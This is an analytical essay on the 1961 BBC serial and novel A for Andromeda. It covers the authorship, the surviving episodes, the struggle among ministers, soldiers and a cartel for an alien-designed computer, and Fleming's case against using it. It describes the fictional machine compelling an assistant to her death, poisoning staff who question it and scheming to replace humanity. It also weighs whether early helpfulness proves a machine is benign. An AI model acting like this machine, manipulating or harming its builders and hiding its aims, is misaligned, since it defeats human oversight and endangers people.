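# Government, Military and Corporate Rivalry over the Machine in A for Andromeda

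## What is A for Andromeda, and who wants the machine?

*A for Andromeda* is a British science fiction story about a computer that Britain builds from instructions sent by radio from space. Its two main versions are a seven-part television serial, which the BBC broadcast from 3 October to 14 November 1961, and a novel, which Souvenir Press published in London in February 1962. Both are credited to Fred Hoyle, a Cambridge astronomer, and John Elliot, a BBC writer and producer. A sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, appeared on television in the summer of 1962 and as a book in 1964.

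The story takes place around 1970, about a decade after the serial was first broadcast. The machine supplies designs for a weapon and a medicine through an artificial woman, Andromeda, and ministers, soldiers, an American general and a business cartel all come to want it. John Fleming, the scientist who decoded the message, comes to think that nobody should use the machine. The BBC later destroyed most of the serial, so much of what people now write about it relies on scripts, photographs, the novel and each other's summaries.

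### Who wrote what

Hoyle was famous for work on how stars make the chemical elements, and had already published two novels, *The Black Cloud* (1957) and *Ossian's Ride* (1958). Norman James, a BBC designer who hoped to become a producer, asked about the rights to *Ossian's Ride* and learned that Hoyle was interested in writing something new for television. James brought in Elliot. According to We Are Cult's *Sixty Years Of ‘A for Andromeda’*, Hoyle then told the plot to BBC staff over a couple of hours in a Cambridge pub. The story's starting point was Project Ozma, one of the first attempts to pick up radio signals from other civilisations, which the American astronomer Frank Drake had just begun. Elliot delivered draft scripts in March and April 1961, and had to expand them when the BBC lengthened each episode from 30 minutes to 45.

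Hoyle supplied the outline, and Elliot claimed credit for the characters, dialogue and plot structure. Later readers mostly side with Elliot. Vintage Pop Fictions' *A for Andromeda* (2019) credits Hoyle with the idea and story of the novel and Elliot with the writing, and Mystery File (2022) reports a general view that Elliot did most of the writing on the serial and the two novels. The review blog Oikofuge finds the narrative voice quite unlike that of Hoyle's solo novels. These judgements rest on style rather than on records of who wrote what. At least one change is known to be Elliot's. Hoyle imagined Andromeda as androgynous, and Elliot made the character a young woman.

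If Elliot's claim is right, much of the story's portrait of ministers and generals is his, though Hoyle's fame makes it easy to read as an eminent scientist's opinion of the people who fund science. Elliot had made documentaries, including the BBC's first filmed television series, *War in the Air*, and had spent 1955 and 1956 as a film and television officer at the United Nations in New York, according to the British Entertainment History Project's *John Elliot*. None of these accounts establishes how much of the rivalry Hoyle had already put into the outline in that pub.

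### The story

In *A for Andromeda*, a giant radio telescope stands at Bouldershaw Fell, which Marcus (2018) places in the Yorkshire Dales. The *Radio Times*, the BBC's listings magazine, introduced the first episode with staff making routine tests on the eve of the telescope's opening. The telescope picks up a signal from the direction of Andromeda, and Fleming, one of its two young designers, recognises a computer program in the signal.

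In the novel, Fleming tells officials in Whitehall, the seat of British government, that the message has three sections. *The Computer*, a web page of extracts from the book, quotes his description of the first as "a mathematical requirement which can be interpreted as a design". The second is the program proper, and the third is data for the machine to work on. Whoever sent the message therefore needs a recipient with money, a site and engineers to build the machine and run a program that no human wrote. The British government builds it at Thorness, a military research base in Scotland.

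Once running, the machine has a long question-and-answer session with its builders and works out the chemistry and biology of life on Earth. According to the synopsis on the web page *A for Andromeda*, the biochemist Madeleine Dawnay joins the team at this stage. She follows the machine's instructions to make simple living cells and then a one-eyed, jelly-like creature that the staff call Cyclops.

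Christine, an assistant on the project, dies in the fifth episode after taking hold of two exposed high-voltage terminals on the machine. Accounts differ on how far the machine intended this. We Are Cult calls the killing inadvertent, while Nicoll (2018), in *Static Connection*, a review of the novel, describes a destructive scan of Christine's body. The account closest to the broadcast is the *Radio Times* text of 31 October 1961, which the British Film Institute (BFI) reproduces in its catalogue entry *The Murderer*. In that text, the machine compels Christine to grasp the terminal "in an attempt to extend its knowledge of humanity". The BBC thus described the act to viewers as deliberate, though her death may have been a side effect.

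The machine uses what it learns from Christine in its next set of instructions, which are for a human embryo. Within months the embryo grows into Andromeda, a woman who looks like Christine but is blonde. (Julie Christie, then a drama student, played both parts.) Andromeda communicates with the machine through the same terminals and speaks for it. The machine destroys Cyclops, who is no longer needed.

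Andromeda then designs a missile that brings down a foreign weapon orbiting over Britain. The government trades the rights to the enzyme, a healing substance designed through her, to the cartel Intel. The armed forces take control of the project. Fleming, by now shut out, gets into the computer room and, in the serial, wrecks the machine with an axe. Andromeda, free of its control, burns the copies of the message held at the base and escapes with Fleming to a nearby island, where she falls into a deep pool in a cave and appears to drown. Soldiers take Fleming back to Thorness. In the sequel, Intel turns out to have had a duplicate set of plans all along.

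### What survives of the serial

The BBC threw out its copies of *A for Andromeda*, as it did with many programmes of the period. In 2005 a private collector gave it a 16mm print of the sixth episode, "The Face of the Tiger". The print lacks only the mock television interview that opened each episode, in which Professor Reinhart, the head of the project, looks back on events. A sound recording of the whole last episode, "The Last Mystery", turned up late in 2006, according to the Hoyle estate's page *With John Elliot*.

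| Episode | Broadcast in 1961 | Film or sound that survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, "The Message" | 3 October | Clips |
| 2 and 3 | 10 and 17 October | Clips |
| 4 | 24 October | None known |
| 5, "The Murderer" | 31 October | None known |
| 6, "The Face of the Tiger" | 7 November | Complete except for the opening interview |
| 7, "The Last Mystery" | 14 November | Final reel of film; complete sound |

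Still photographs fill some of the gaps. John Cura photographed all seven episodes from a television screen as they were broadcast, and the 2006 DVD set *The Andromeda Anthology* presents his pictures in order with captions and the surviving film. DVDCompare's *A for Andromeda (TV) (1961)* (2015) lists the reconstruction at 147 minutes, compared with more than five hours for the original. The DVD set also includes the scripts and the *Radio Times* articles as PDFs. The novel is easy to find because Gollancz reprinted it with its sequel in October 2020, in a volume also titled *The Andromeda Anthology*.

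The episode that survives almost whole shows the government putting Andromeda to work and bargaining with Intel. The earlier decisions, such as whether and where to build the machine, fall in the lost episodes. The scripts are the best evidence for those episodes, though actors and directors change lines in the studio. The novel is a weaker guide to what viewers saw, because Elliot could make changes when he turned the scripts into a book.

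More of *A for Andromeda* could still turn up. In March 2026 a film charity announced that it had found two lost episodes of *Doctor Who* among a dead collector's possessions (Lawless, *Two episodes of Doctor Who were just rediscovered*, Associated Press). Nothing comparable from *A for Andromeda* seems to have been found since the discoveries of 2005 and 2006.

Later summaries need checking, sometimes on basic points. The BBC broadcast seven episodes, but Oikofuge gives the serial eight and Mystery File gives it six. Hoyle's first outline was for eight, which may explain the higher figure. Marcus, writing in 2018, still believed that only about 11 minutes survived. Accounts also differ on where the message comes from. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *A for Andromeda* has it coming from the Andromeda Galaxy, about two and a half million light years away. Time magazine's review of the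 novel put the source at a thousand million million miles, or about 170 light years, which is well inside our own galaxy.

The sources disagree about which ministry Ratcliff heads. *The Face of the Tiger*, on the fan-written Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki, lists both him and Burdett as Ministers of Defence in the sixth episode. The cast list on the web page *A for Andromeda (1961)* makes Ratcliff, played by Ernest Hare, the Minister of Science. The second version is more plausible, since a cabinet is unlikely to have two defence ministers. If it is right, a civilian department takes part in the government's decision about what to do with Andromeda.

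### The parties

Most of the people who will compete for the machine appear on screen before anyone knows about it. The BFI's *The Message* lists the cast of the first episode, which includes the civil servant J. M. Osborne, the American General Vandenberg, the Ministry of Defence's agent Judy Adamson and the scientist Dennis Bridger, who will sell secrets to Intel. The telescope is a government concern from the start, and officials and soldiers are already watching the site when the message arrives.

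**The government.** Osborne deals with the scientists on behalf of the ministers, who include a Minister of Science, a Minister of Defence and the Prime Minister. Nicoll describes the novel's Britain as relying on the United States for protection against the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, with the telescope as one of the few achievements it can boast of. We Are Cult describes the serial's government as "desperate for the glory of a new golden age". A machine that nobody else owns would satisfy that desire. Fleming's briefing in the novel suggests that this would be such a machine, since it would work in thousandths of a millionth of a second, while the newest computers work in millionths.

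The Ministry of Defence's first concern is secrecy, so the machine goes to Thorness and, in the novel, the only official copy of the design stays in a vault on the base. Adamson works there as a press officer while reporting on the scientists. In one scene from the novel, Fleming tells her without much prompting that the machine's memory has six cores, each a three-metre cube kept close to absolute zero, and is "much bigger" than a human brain. Her loyalties shift, and by the end of the serial she agrees with Fleming that Andromeda must be stopped.

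Dr Geers directs Thorness, a base that worked on rockets before the message came. The machine is therefore housed in a weapons establishment, under a director whose job is to produce weapons. Of the people with authority over the machine, Geers is the closest to it, and he has an obvious use in mind for anything it can design, though this doesn't make him a schemer.

Vandenberg represents the United States, the ally on which British defence depends. The synopsis in *A for Andromeda* calls him "the real power in 'aircraft carrier' Britain", meaning a country that Washington values mainly as a base. He is formally a friend, which gives him a claim to be consulted about anything with a military use and makes it awkward for British ministers to keep a discovery to themselves.

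**Intel** is an international business cartel, which Marcus places in Switzerland. It is unrelated to the chip company founded in 1968. The cartel's agent, Kaufmann, wants commercial possession of whatever the message yields and has no scruples about how he gets it. A Monash University page on the name describes "incidental acts of espionage and murder" in the first story. Unlike the other parties, Intel has no official standing at the start, so it has to buy access.

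The scientists are divided. Reinhart, who supervised the telescope, leads the project and answers to ministers for it. Dawnay wants to complete the biological experiment and does so despite Fleming's objections, though she later sides with him. Bridger, who designed the telescope with Fleming, wants money and takes it from Intel. When Adamson confronts him, he runs and falls from a cliff to his death.

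Fleming's initial view of the machine is less clear than his later one. In We Are Cult's account of the serial, he impatiently urges the government to build it, then decides within the first two episodes that it is too dangerous. In Nicoll's account of the novel, the government goes ahead despite his "profound concerns". But in the novel's Whitehall scene he dwells on how fast the machine will be, which sounds more like an argument for building it. He may have been both enthusiastic and worried. Either way, he worked on the machine for some time. According to the *Radio Times*, in the fifth episode he suggests, against his better judgement, wiring Cyclops directly to it.

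## How do the government, the military and Intel compete for the machine?

At first only Fleming can explain what the message is, and the people with the money have to decide whether to believe him. Oikofuge quotes the scene from the novel in which a government minister sums up the claim that beings who have never been in contact with Earth have "conveniently sent us the design and programme" for an electronic machine of a type people already possess. The Minister asks, "Is it likely?" and Fleming replies, "It's what happened."

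The objection is reasonable, because electronic computers were only about fifteen years old when Elliot wrote the scene. A message that suits them so well is suspiciously well timed, and Fleming doesn't explain the coincidence. The Minister questions only whether the message is real, and neither man asks in this exchange why the senders would want such a machine on Earth. Once the Minister accepts the message as genuine, his objection is gone, and the government has an offer of a better computer than anyone else owns.

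TVmaze's *A for Andromeda - Episode Guide* says that in the second episode the country is in panic and scientists, the military and "internationals" are all competing to learn what the message contains, which apparently only Fleming knows. The panic is doubtful, since the government is keeping the project secret, but the competition is easier to believe. Fleming's bargaining position is strongest at this point because nobody can build the machine without him, and the officials will need him less once he has explained the message.

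### The move to Thorness

Fleming decoded the message on a computer at the London Institute of Electronics, but the machine itself goes to Thorness. In Oikofuge's account of the novel, the Ministry of Defence runs the work there and the American military oversees it. Fleming gets his machine, but the Ministry decides who may enter the base and who may see the plans. Reinhart still leads the project. The Ministry gains most from the move, because only people it has cleared can now take part in arguments about the machine.

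The armed forces may have had a claim even earlier. Vineyard (2022), reviewing both serials for Mystery File, writes that the telescope was meant to help the military intercept potential enemies' radio traffic, and that Fleming was scanning deep space out of his own curiosity. Vineyard gets several names wrong (Bridger becomes "Brenner"), so this account needs some caution. If it is right, it would explain why the Ministry wanted an agent at the telescope.

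In the novel, according to Nicoll, neither Fleming nor Adamson has a key to the vault that holds the design. The arrangement guards against foreign spies and also against Fleming, who understands the design better than anyone but can't get at it without help.

A vault protects only the papers, though. Oikofuge describes the message as a repeating signal, so another country with a good enough receiver could in principle have recorded it. Britain's advantage was that Bouldershaw Fell had, according to Nicoll, the most powerful radio telescope on Earth. By the last episode, set in 1972, the message has stopped, so nobody can record it again and the papers at Thorness become far more valuable.

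Vandenberg has a say even here because Britain depends on the United States. Oikofuge enjoys the novel's "languid British civil servants contending with a bullying American military presence", which suggests that the officials give ground slowly and grudgingly. Britain would also need the Americans less if it could design its own advanced weapons, which gives ministers a reason to want the machine that they would be unlikely to share with Vandenberg.

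### How Intel gets in

Intel has no such standing, and its involvement begins with Bridger. In Vineyard's account he is already selling information to the cartel when Adamson arrives at the telescope, before anyone has heard the signal. If that is right, Intel was already paying a source inside a government research station when the message arrived, and did not recruit him to steal it. He happened to be working beside the man who decoded it.

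After the team moves to Scotland, Kaufmann presses Bridger to keep supplying him. Kaufmann's chauffeur, Egon, fires a rifle at Adamson to scare her away. TheTVDB's summary of the serial's third episode, *The Miracle*, mentions that a government agent watching Bridger is killed. It doesn't identify the killer, though Intel is the obvious suspect.

Adamson confronts Bridger, who runs and falls to his death. TheTVDB places the fall in the fourth episode, while We Are Cult lists Frank Windsor, who played Bridger, in the first three. Either way, Bridger dies before Andromeda exists, so he could have sold Intel the message and the machine's design but no information about her.

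The Ministry seems to have won this round. It has found the leak, and Intel has lost its man on the base. But the Ministry can't recover what Bridger had already passed on, and its later conduct suggests it never realised how much that was.

### The interceptor

In the sixth episode, foreign missiles begin to pass over Britain in orbit without attacking anything. In a speech quoted on the Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki, Vandenberg explains that "somebody in the East wants us to know they've got the technical edge". Nobody can intercept the missiles, and he thinks whoever launched them wants the whole world to see that.

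Vandenberg names no country in that speech. Nicoll, describing the novel, calls the missiles Soviet and nuclear-capable but quotes no passage that identifies the power behind them, so "Soviet" may be Nicoll's own word. It is certainly the natural reading, since the Warsaw Pact is already Britain's enemy in the novel and few viewers in 1961 would have wondered which Eastern power had orbital missiles. The vagueness may have let the BBC avoid accusing a real government of something it hadn't done.

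Vandenberg, an American, says "us" and "our heads" when he talks about missiles flying over Britain. He treats the threat as shared and will presumably expect a share in the remedy.

The Ministry of Defence has the Thorness team put Andromeda and the machine to work on the problem. They design an interceptor, Britain builds it, and in the serial it brings down one of the missiles. In Nicoll's account of the novel, this all happens "in almost no time". According to TheTVDB, everyone is delighted except Fleming.

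This event changes the parties' positions more than any earlier one. Until now the machine has been an expensive research project whose main products were some living cells, Cyclops and Andromeda. It has also killed an assistant, Christine, though the synopsis on the web page *A for Andromeda* says that the staff wrote off her death as an accident. Now it has defended the country, giving the Ministry a weapon that nobody else has and Geers the best result a weapons establishment could hope for. The government has used a British missile to deal with a threat from the East, which must improve its standing with Vandenberg.

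Fleming loses influence, although the interceptor doesn't disprove anything he has said. It shows that the machine's designs work, but not that the machine is safe to keep. A minister who has just watched the machine save the country from humiliation is unlikely to make that distinction.

### Wider uses, and the ban on Fleming

The Ministry soon plans to use the machine for more than missiles. According to the Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki, it plans to use Andromeda to improve British industry as well as the armed forces, and the synopsis on *A for Andromeda* says the machine also works on economic problems. Vineyard describes a Prime Minister and a military who can see the machine only as a way to rebuild Britain's lost glories. Nicoll concludes from the novel that whichever nation owns the machine will dominate the world, so the British government will never give it up.

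These wider uses make the machine much harder to switch off. An interceptor counters one threat, and if the foreign power had stopped its flights, a cautious government could have decided that the job was done. More departments now have a stake in the machine, and they will always have a use for it because industry and the economy always need more help.

Fleming keeps trying to destroy both Andromeda and the machine, so the authorities revoke his access. The Ministry sees this as an ordinary precaution against one of its own scientists, because the country's defence now depends on the machine. But it also keeps out the person most likely to notice that something is wrong, and most of the people still allowed into the computer room have good reasons to want the machine to keep running.

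### The enzyme deal

In the novel, Nicoll reports, the healing substance begins as a salve that the machine has to provide after burning Andromeda's hands to punish her for disobedience. In the serial, the government makes its trade deal for the enzyme with Kaufmann himself, which horrifies Fleming.

According to TheTVDB, Bridger was caught passing information to Intel, so by the time of the deal the Ministry knows who had been paying him. The government is selling to the firm that corrupted one of its scientists and whose chauffeur shot at one of its agents. Ministers probably wanted the income, and a defence establishment has no obvious way to manufacture a medicine and sell it around the world. Intel, an international cartel, does, so the deal may have seemed sensible to everyone present.

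Before the deal, Intel wants to get hold of the project's secrets and the Ministry wants to protect them. Afterwards, both benefit when Andromeda works and lose if Fleming stops her. Kaufmann can deal with ministers openly, and the Ministry has a reason to leave Intel's past alone, since investigating who paid Bridger would now threaten a government contract.

The deal covers only the enzyme. It gives Intel no right to the machine, the message or whatever Andromeda designs next, so the cartel still has a strong reason to want its own machine.

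The machine repeatedly gives people something useful that they stand to lose if it goes. Dawnay gets the chance to create life, and argues for carrying on when Fleming wants to stop. The Ministry gets an interceptor, ministers get help with the economy, and Intel gets a medicine to sell. Fleming's warnings remain as sound as before, but acting on them means giving up more each time. The project continues even after a corrupted version of the enzyme formula makes Dawnay and her assistants gravely ill.

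Nicoll blames the government's behaviour on bad character, calling the novel's politicians "power-hungry, self-serving moral vacuums" who might accept the end of humanity as long as it came after their own deaths. That may be fair to some of them, but a conscientious minister with hostile missiles overhead would also have kept the machine that could shoot them down, and would have worried about who might get the design if Britain gave up its lead. In the novel, Andromeda tells Fleming frankly that the plan is to replace humanity. She risks little by telling him, because the people he would report it to have so many reasons not to listen.

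### The military takes over

By the seventh episode the Ministry of Defence has complete control of the project, according to the Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki. Reinhart loses the most, since the project had been his. Fleming, Dawnay, Reinhart and Adamson finally agree that Andromeda must be stopped, but they no longer have the authority to stop her. If Reinhart and Dawnay had joined Fleming when the machine was still producing cells in a tank, the three might have halted the work by refusing to do it.

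The Ministry has gained the base and lost its informant, because Adamson is now on the other side. It still has plenty of soldiers. The cast of the last episode includes a Major Quadring, a corporal and two sentries, and Vineyard has the Royal Marines in charge of security. (The real army helped with the filming. It lent a helicopter for the scenes of staff arriving at Thorness, and the launch in which the soldiers chase Fleming.)

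None of this protects the machine from people who already know the base. Fleming gets into the computer room by deception and wrecks the machine, freeing Andromeda, who couldn't act against it while it controlled her. The guards have no reason to suspect her, so she is able to open the safe and burn the copies of the message, which Fleming couldn't reach.

One fire is enough to erase the design because the message is no longer arriving from space and the Ministry had kept all its copies at Thorness, under the same secrecy that kept Fleming away from it. If the government had followed ordinary scientific practice and sent copies to universities, destroying the machine would have let Fleming and Andromeda delay its return by a few years at most.

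Viewers in November 1961 had little reason to doubt that the machine was gone for good. Vineyard notes that the first serial stands alone and that its Intel subplot seems to drop out before the end. Bridger's sales to Kaufmann were left unresolved. Oikofuge wonders how much of the sequel Elliot already had in mind, and there may have been no plan.

### The second machine

The sequel survives complete, so what Intel does next is better documented than how its involvement began. Andromeda turns out to be alive, and the government takes her and Fleming into custody. The Silver Scream's summary of the second episode says that the government isn't very interested in them now that the machine and the code are gone. It puts them under house arrest in a small former army housing unit. That makes sense if nobody can ever rebuild the machine, but Intel knows that it can be rebuilt and sends Kaufmann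 to kidnap them.

He takes them to Azaran, a fictional country that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Andromeda Breakthrough, The* describes as a Middle Eastern oil state. There Fleming learns that Azaran and Intel have an agreement and have built a second machine from the code Bridger stole, with help from Jan Neilson, a former friend of Fleming's. Because of Bridger's theft, the code had survived when Andromeda burned the papers. Vineyard says that the sequel begins exactly where the first serial ended. Since nobody could build a computer of that size in a few days, Intel must have been building its copy during the first story, quite possibly while Kaufmann was negotiating for the enzyme.

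The copy doesn't work when Fleming arrives. Intel has the design but not the people who ran the original, and Bridger died too early to tell the company anything about Andromeda. That would explain the kidnapping. Dawnay is in Azaran too. According to Vineyard, she was kidnapped with the others, but in The Silver Scream's more detailed account she works for Intel by choice, because Azaran is poor and needs help with its farming. If so, Intel recruited her with the same kind of offer that won over the British, a chance to do something useful for a good purpose with a machine whose owner she might otherwise have avoided.

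The British government owned the machine in Scotland and sold Intel one of the machine's products, whereas in Azaran Intel brings the plans and the local government supplies a site out of Britain's reach. According to the publisher's description of the sequel novel, on Risingshadow's *Andromeda Breakthrough*, the country's dictator hopes to use the machine for his own world ambitions. The partnership doesn't last in the television version, where Intel has backed a military coup in Azaran by the fourth episode, according to IMDb's *Storm Centres*.

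The cartel doesn't stay in charge for long either. Its representative in Azaran, Mlle Gamboule, falls under the new machine's influence, much as Christine did with the first. The Monash University page *Intel* describes the cartel as bent on world domination, but raises the question of whether the plans are Intel's or the computer's.

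## Why does Fleming say the machine should not be used, and is he right?

Fleming thinks the machine works for whoever sent the message, and that people who use it will end up serving the senders' purpose instead of their own. He reaches this view after helping to build the machine, so his opponents could fairly ask why he didn't think of it sooner.

We Are Cult says Fleming urged the government to build the machine, while Nicoll says he was worried from the start. In the serial, he probably pushed for the machine at first and turned against it around the time the team switched it on. The *Radio Times* text for the fifth episode, reproduced by the BFI, describes him as the man "who built the computer", and The Silver Scream's episode guide has him growing suspicious in the third episode, as Dawnay decodes the instructions for life. His early view is less clear in the novel. He gives the Minister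 no warning in the scene Oikofuge quotes, but Nicoll may be describing a change that Elliot made for the book, or may have moved later doubts forward to fit a short summary.

### The argument

The summaries report Fleming's fears and his outbursts more than his reasoning. Put in order, his case seems to run like this:

1. Whoever sent the message wanted something, and the machine is working towards it.
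2. The builders can't tell what that is from the machine's design, or from the help it gives them early on.
3. The machine gains influence by being useful.
4. A state that depends on the machine won't switch it off, even when it has good reason to.

If all this is true, the safe time to stop is before the machine becomes valuable, when there is also the least proof against it.

Fleming openly says the machine has its own purpose. According to the synopsis on the web page *A for Andromeda*, he becomes convinced that it wants to dominate the world. He also seems to think its usefulness is the danger, since, according to TheTVDB, he regards its partnership with Andromeda as a menace even after the interceptor. The rest is inference from his behaviour. He keeps opposing the machine after it has helped the country, which makes sense only if he thinks early help proves nothing. Eventually he stops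 asking the government to act and acts himself.

### What he sees at Thorness

The terminals that kill Christine stand on either side of the machine's main display. According to the synopsis, Fleming suspects they are there to communicate directly with susceptible brains. His colleagues ignore his warnings, and Christine is operating the machine alone on the evening she dies.

The assistant's death is the best early reason to take Fleming seriously, because he had suggested what the terminals were for before anyone died. The staff called it an accident, but that doesn't explain why she would grasp two live conductors. What compelled her is less clear, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests hypnosis by Cyclops, the machine or both. Her death also doesn't prove malice, since a machine designed on another world might not have known that the current would kill her.

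The machine next provides instructions for a human embryo. Fleming is horrified and demands that the staff kill it, but they refuse. He can't yet know that it will grow into a copy of Christine, so he is asking them to destroy a human embryo on suspicion. Dawnay has just been given the means to make a human being, and few biochemists would have stopped there. Once Andromeda grows up with Christine's face, it is hard to deny that Christine's death served the machine's purposes.

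By the sixth episode Dawnay also has doubts about the machine. They matter more than Fleming's, because she has made everything the machine specified and would lose the greatest experiment of her career if it were shut down. The summaries don't explain what changed her mind, but the usual account of the serial puts her doubts before her illness, so she isn't simply reacting to being poisoned.

Dawnay agrees to enter a false program telling the machine that Andromeda is dead. The plan fails because Andromeda, who is still loyal to the machine, soon finds the program and reverses it. The attempt suggests that Dawnay and Fleming thought the machine had no independent way of checking on Andromeda, and that they could weaken it by cutting it off from her.

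The machine then corrupts the enzyme formula. In most accounts of the serial, this makes Dawnay and her assistants ill, but according to the synopsis, it kills some laboratory staff and Fleming was the intended victim. Vineyard says the machine attacks Dawnay with flesh-eating bacteria because she has questioned it. In each version the machine uses its knowledge of biology to harm people, so ignorance no longer excuses it. In the novel it also burns Andromeda's hands as a punishment, which it probably wouldn't do unless it understood pain.

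Fleming bears some responsibility. We Are Cult points out that he sets off deadly reactions by upsetting the machine's plans, and a defender of the machine could call the poisoning self-defence. That argument doesn't cover Christine, who had done nothing to threaten the machine.

In the last episode Andromeda tries to kill Fleming and fails. She then confesses that she is the machine's slave and that it is working to take over humanity. Her confession is stronger evidence of the machine's intentions than her frankness in the novel, where she still speaks for the machine and sees no harm in his knowing. Fleming no longer has to guess at those intentions, though Andromeda may not know what the senders intended.

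### Objections to his case

Expecting friendly senders was reasonable in 1961. Nicoll notes that astronomers were just beginning to search for signals, and could plausibly imagine that civilisations were too far apart to invade one another and could only converse peacefully. kirkwood40's *Fred Hoyle & John Elliot. A is for Andromeda (1962)* (2013), a blog review of the novel, argues that a society willing to devote the resources to such transmissions is as likely to be reproducing itself as announcing its presence. The content of the message supports this darker view, because a greeting would not require a program that makes living bodies. However, generous senders might also have thought a powerful computer was the most useful thing they could give.

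A harder objection is that the machine does a great deal of good. The interceptor works and the enzyme heals damaged tissue. Fleming's best answer is that a hostile machine would have helped too, because at first it needs people to supply its electricity and carry out its chemistry. If friendly and hostile machines would both behave well at the start, the builders can learn very little from good behaviour about which kind they have.

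The problem with this answer is that a friendly machine could never prove it was friendly. If the message were harmless, following Fleming's rule would mean giving up a medicine for no reason. The rule makes sense only if trusting a hostile machine would do far more harm than refusing a friendly one. He can argue that it would, since refusing a friendly machine loses some inventions, while trusting a hostile one may lose humanity. That argument justifies caution, but the evidence that this particular machine is hostile has to come from Christine's death and the poisoned enzyme.

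Some scientists share his doubt that anyone could check such a message. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain of making a message safe if it is complex enough to need a computer to read it. They still favour reading one, because they think the danger is small and the possible benefit large. By the same reasoning, Fleming's colleagues could have accepted that the message could not be checked and still built the machine.

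In Vineyard's account, Fleming also comes to believe that the machine controls Dawnay and the others around it as much as it controls Andromeda. This isn't absurd after Christine's death, but it conveniently lets him dismiss every colleague who sees some value in the work. Dawnay's part in the false program counts against his belief, because she could hardly have tried to deceive the machine if it had controlled her as fully as it controlled Andromeda.

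Fleming predicts that a state dependent on the machine won't switch it off, but the government never faces a clear test of this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports "much controversy within the government" before it decides to exploit Andromeda. Still, the project survives one death and then a poisoning, so Fleming has good reason to expect it to survive the next disaster.

Another objection is that a rival might build a machine if Britain gives up its own. This objection is much weaker once the signal has stopped. Fleming's wish to destroy the machine is therefore easier to defend at the end of the story than when he first expresses it, at least given what he knows, which doesn't include Intel's copy.

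Fleming is also a poor advocate. In the serial, according to We Are Cult, he broods, drinks, picks fights and forces a kiss on Andromeda to teach her the difference between nice and nasty. A viewer, J. A. K. Fraser of Dornock in Scotland, complained to the BBC programme *Points of View* about Fleming's "overacted hysterical outbursts". Malkin Towers Book Blog (2025), reviewing the novel, names only Adamson, Dawnay and Andromeda as the stable characters. Fleming's flaws don't make his argument wrong, but much of his early case rests on his own suspicions, and officials had little reason to trust his judgement.

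Fleming doesn't win the argument with Andromeda by reasoning. Nicoll says that in the novel Andromeda can find no valid answer to the machine's claim that humanity was as good as dead once it had built it. Fleming rejects the conclusion and appeals to her feelings. He could have pointed out that a machine certain of victory would have no need to kill him.

### Can anyone control it?

The Ministry, Vandenberg and Intel disagree about who should have the machine. Each can admit that it would be dangerous if somebody else had it, and this makes them want it more. Fleming's objection applies equally to all three, and would apply to a better owner too, because owning the machine gives them its products but doesn't let them choose its aims.

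Most of what happens at Thorness supports Fleming. The Ministry's security does nothing to prevent Christine's death or the poisoning. Guards can keep out spies, but they don't protect the staff from instructions they carry out willingly.

But "nobody can control it" is too strong if it means that nobody can stop it. The machine can't move, and an axe is enough to destroy it. Its builders could have cut off the power on any day of the project. They couldn't, however, keep using it and be sure that they, not the machine, were deciding what it was for. That narrower claim is enough for Fleming's case, and it means that much of the blame belongs to the people who could have stopped and chose not to.

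### The axe

Fleming tries warnings and the false program before he uses force. By the end, Dawnay, Reinhart and Adamson agree with him, so he isn't acting on a private obsession.

They have no authority to decide for the country, though. Fleming, unlike ministers, doesn't answer to voters, and he destroys a machine that the government believes it needs for defence. He gets into the room by deceiving people whose job is to protect it. Summaries of the serial mention no attempt to bring Andromeda before the Prime Minister between her confession and Fleming's use of the axe. She might have refused to talk, and the machine might have punished her for talking. But her testimony was the best new evidence Fleming had, and it might have persuaded a minister who had ignored his suspicions.

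The case for acting without permission depends on whether the machine was about to become too powerful to stop. If it was, an appeal to ministers could have used up the last chance. Otherwise, Fleming should have appealed to them first. The summaries give no timetable for the takeover, but they mention attempts on his life, so he at least had reason to think he might not live long enough to persuade them.

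In TheTVDB's *The Last Mystery* (2006), a summary of the final episode, Dawnay is close to death when Andromeda tells Fleming that he can use the machine to find an antidote. Other accounts say only that he worked out the correct formula. If he needed the machine to do that, wrecking it a little earlier than he did might have killed Dawnay, his most important ally.

The axe would have achieved little if Andromeda hadn't burned the plans. kirkwood40 traces her rebellion to Christine, whose human feelings the machine copied along with her body. According to Vineyard, she has a more practical motive, because she realises that the machine will eventually destroy her too. Fleming has some reason to hope for her help, since he has been appealing to her human side, but relying on it is still a gamble. If she had stayed loyal, the government could have used the plans to rebuild the machine, with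 Fleming in prison.

Destroying the machine was probably the right choice, given what Fleming knew by then. He had strong evidence that it meant harm, and the people in charge had kept it running after earlier harm. However, he skipped a last appeal that might have worked, which weakens the case for his choice.

### What the sequel changes

*The Andromeda Breakthrough* revises the senders' motives. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, they give other worlds "salutary shocks" because the inhabitants of planets around yellow stars tend to wipe themselves out with nuclear weapons or other devices. The encyclopedia calls this implausible. Oikofuge also finds it unconvincing in the sequel novel, and suspects it is there to deliver a moral about science and scientists.

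If the explanation is true, Fleming was wrong to think that the senders simply wanted to conquer Earth. But he was right that nobody could tell their purpose from the machine, and his own mistake is further evidence of that. The new motive doesn't make the machine safe. A Danish reader's review on LibraryThing says the Thorness machine had left behind a bacterium that consumes the nitrogen in the atmosphere, though another reader there says it reduces the oxygen. Air pressure falls over the sea, huge storms follow, and a forecast gives humanity a year at most, which would leave nobody to learn from the shock.

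The bacterium strengthens the case against ever running the machine, since the Thorness machine produced it and nobody recognised the danger in time, but it badly weakens the case for destroying every copy afterwards. According to the same review, Andromeda gets Intel's machine, which exists because Bridger sold the plans, to produce a remedy that Dawnay then manufactures. If the fire at Thorness had destroyed the design completely, as Fleming intended, people would have had no machine to help them defeat the bacterium.

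In the publisher's description of the sequel novel, Fleming looks for a way to bring the machine under human control, which he had earlier treated as hopeless. Another review on LibraryThing says that he nearly destroys the second machine but stops after deciding that the real threat is the ambition of people who would misuse its knowledge. He is then facing the same question the Ministry and Intel had fought over, which is who should have the machine.

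According to the Danish review, Fleming has Andromeda reset the machine first. That might remove the senders' program, but the machine would still be built to their design. The Fleming of the first story would have asked how anyone could tell whether the reset had worked.

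## What does the rivalry say about early-1960s fears of powerful technology?

While Hoyle and Elliot were writing a story about who should have the machine, British politicians and protesters were arguing over who should control real weapons. Such resemblances are easy to find and prove little about what Hoyle and Elliot intended. Accounts of the production name only one real event as an inspiration, Project Ozma, so without better evidence the defence debate should be treated as context.

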